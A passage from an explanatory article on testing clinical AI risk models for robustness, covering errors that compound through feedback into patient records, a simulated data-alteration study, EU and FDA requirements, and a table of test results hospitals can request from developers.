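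Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a digital fingerprint of the data at the moment of measurement, so that investigators can tell whether anyone later changed them. This would expose tampering between the laboratory and the model, but not a faulty sensor or a doctor's careful choice of words when first writing the note.

### Errors that feed back into the record

A prediction can also become an input. If software writes "high risk" into a patient's record and another program reads it at the next visit, a mistake in the first output affects the second. Let *g* be the amount by which the next score moves when the recorded score moves by one point, and suppose that a fault adds an error *e* at every visit. After *n* visits the total error is

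*e* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ⁻¹).

When *g* = 0.5, the total never exceeds 2*e*, so a one-point fault stays below two points. When *g* = 1, the same fault grows to 100 points after 100 visits on a scale with no upper limit. Altering one record once and checking one prediction cannot distinguish the two cases.

*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) simulates data alterations in the administrative software of a primary-care practice, using 1,000 artificial patients, five linked stages and 100 random runs of each scenario. A 1% alteration repeated over 100 feedback cycles produced a total error of 2.94, compared with 0.31 for accidental drift. A single 10% alteration without feedback produced an error of 0.39, which the preprint describes as indistinguishable from noise in practice. Altering the documentation and coding stages together produced 1.55 times the error of altering one stage.

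These figures can't be read as rates in real clinics, because the preprint has not been peer reviewed, the patients are synthetic, and whoever built the simulation chose the strength of the feedback. The central comparison also changes two things at once, the size of the alteration and the presence of feedback. Some of the growth is simple compounding, since a value that rises by 1% a hundred times ends up 2.7 times as large. The simulation supports the narrower point that a test with one large change can miss a small error that builds up. Whether this happens in a given hospital depends on *g*, which staff can measure by changing a stored score and rerunning the next prediction.

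### What the EU and the United States require

Under the robustness requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems. For systems that keep learning in use, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also protect systems against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body must approve the device.

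The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 15 does not prescribe a perturbation test, a perturbation budget or a maximum flip rate. Its wording on attacks concerns "unauthorised third parties", which fits an intruder on a Bluetooth link better than a doctor authorised to edit the record. The general duty on errors would have to cover the doctor's case.

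The FDA works largely through guidance, which is not binding. Its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion and data poisoning among the threats for developers to consider. Its guidance on device cybersecurity recommends penetration tests and tests with malformed or unexpected inputs. US law requires makers of internet-connected devices to submit a plan for handling security weaknesses. None of these specifies a perturbation test for a risk model, although a developer could use one as evidence.

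Public documents have often given buyers little information. Elnawawy and colleagues reviewed 20 devices that the FDA had approved by the end of 2022, and they list no risk-assessment guideline for 11 of them. Some makers assessed their own software but not the cameras or sensors that supply its data. Those approvals predate the newer guidance, so current submissions may contain more information.

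Finlayson and colleagues opposed withholding vulnerable algorithms until they are fully resilient, because that was not close and patients would miss the benefits in the meantime. They also warned that early rules could entrench a mistaken view of the threat. Both arguments are reasons for caution about a single compulsory test, but a hospital can still ask for test results before it buys an algorithm.

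### What a hospital can ask of a developer

Hospitals seldom have the staff to do all of this themselves. Eniolade argues that most teams lack the statistical skill, the software or the time for a security audit, and that vendors who do the work apply their own criteria. The developer already has the model and the tools, so the following requests are reasonable:

| Request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
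| Flips caused by ordinary measurement error at the hospital's own threshold, with lost and gained alarms counted separately | The threshold determines both who flips and what each flip costs |
| The number of patients who flip if one instrument is wrong for everyone | Shared faults can do most of their damage in a few days |
| A test of the whole chain, with the sensors, phones and record system that the hospital will use | Makers often test their own part alone |
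| For automatic treatment, the largest wrong dose possible before a person must act, and the data on which that limit relies | A limit that reads the same faulty sensor may not hold |
| A list of inputs that come from earlier predictions | Errors in them can build up |
| A test copy of the model that accepts altered records | Hospital staff can check local errors that the developer did not foresee |
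| A stored copy of the inputs and the model version behind every prediction | Staff can find out afterwards whether a wrong value caused a wrong decision |
| New results after each update | The old ones describe a different model |

Every model with a threshold has patients close to it, so it is unreasonable to ask a developer to guarantee that no allowed change will ever flip a prediction. The developer can instead report how many patients are close to the threshold and what happens to them.

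How much testing a hospital should require depends on how the model's output is used. For a score that a doctor reads once a day beside the patient's chart, results for ordinary error and shared faults may be enough. A controller that doses insulin every five minutes warrants the whole list and a search for the worst input that someone with access to the sensor could send. The tests should include a sensor that reads too low for three days as well as one that reads too high for an hour.
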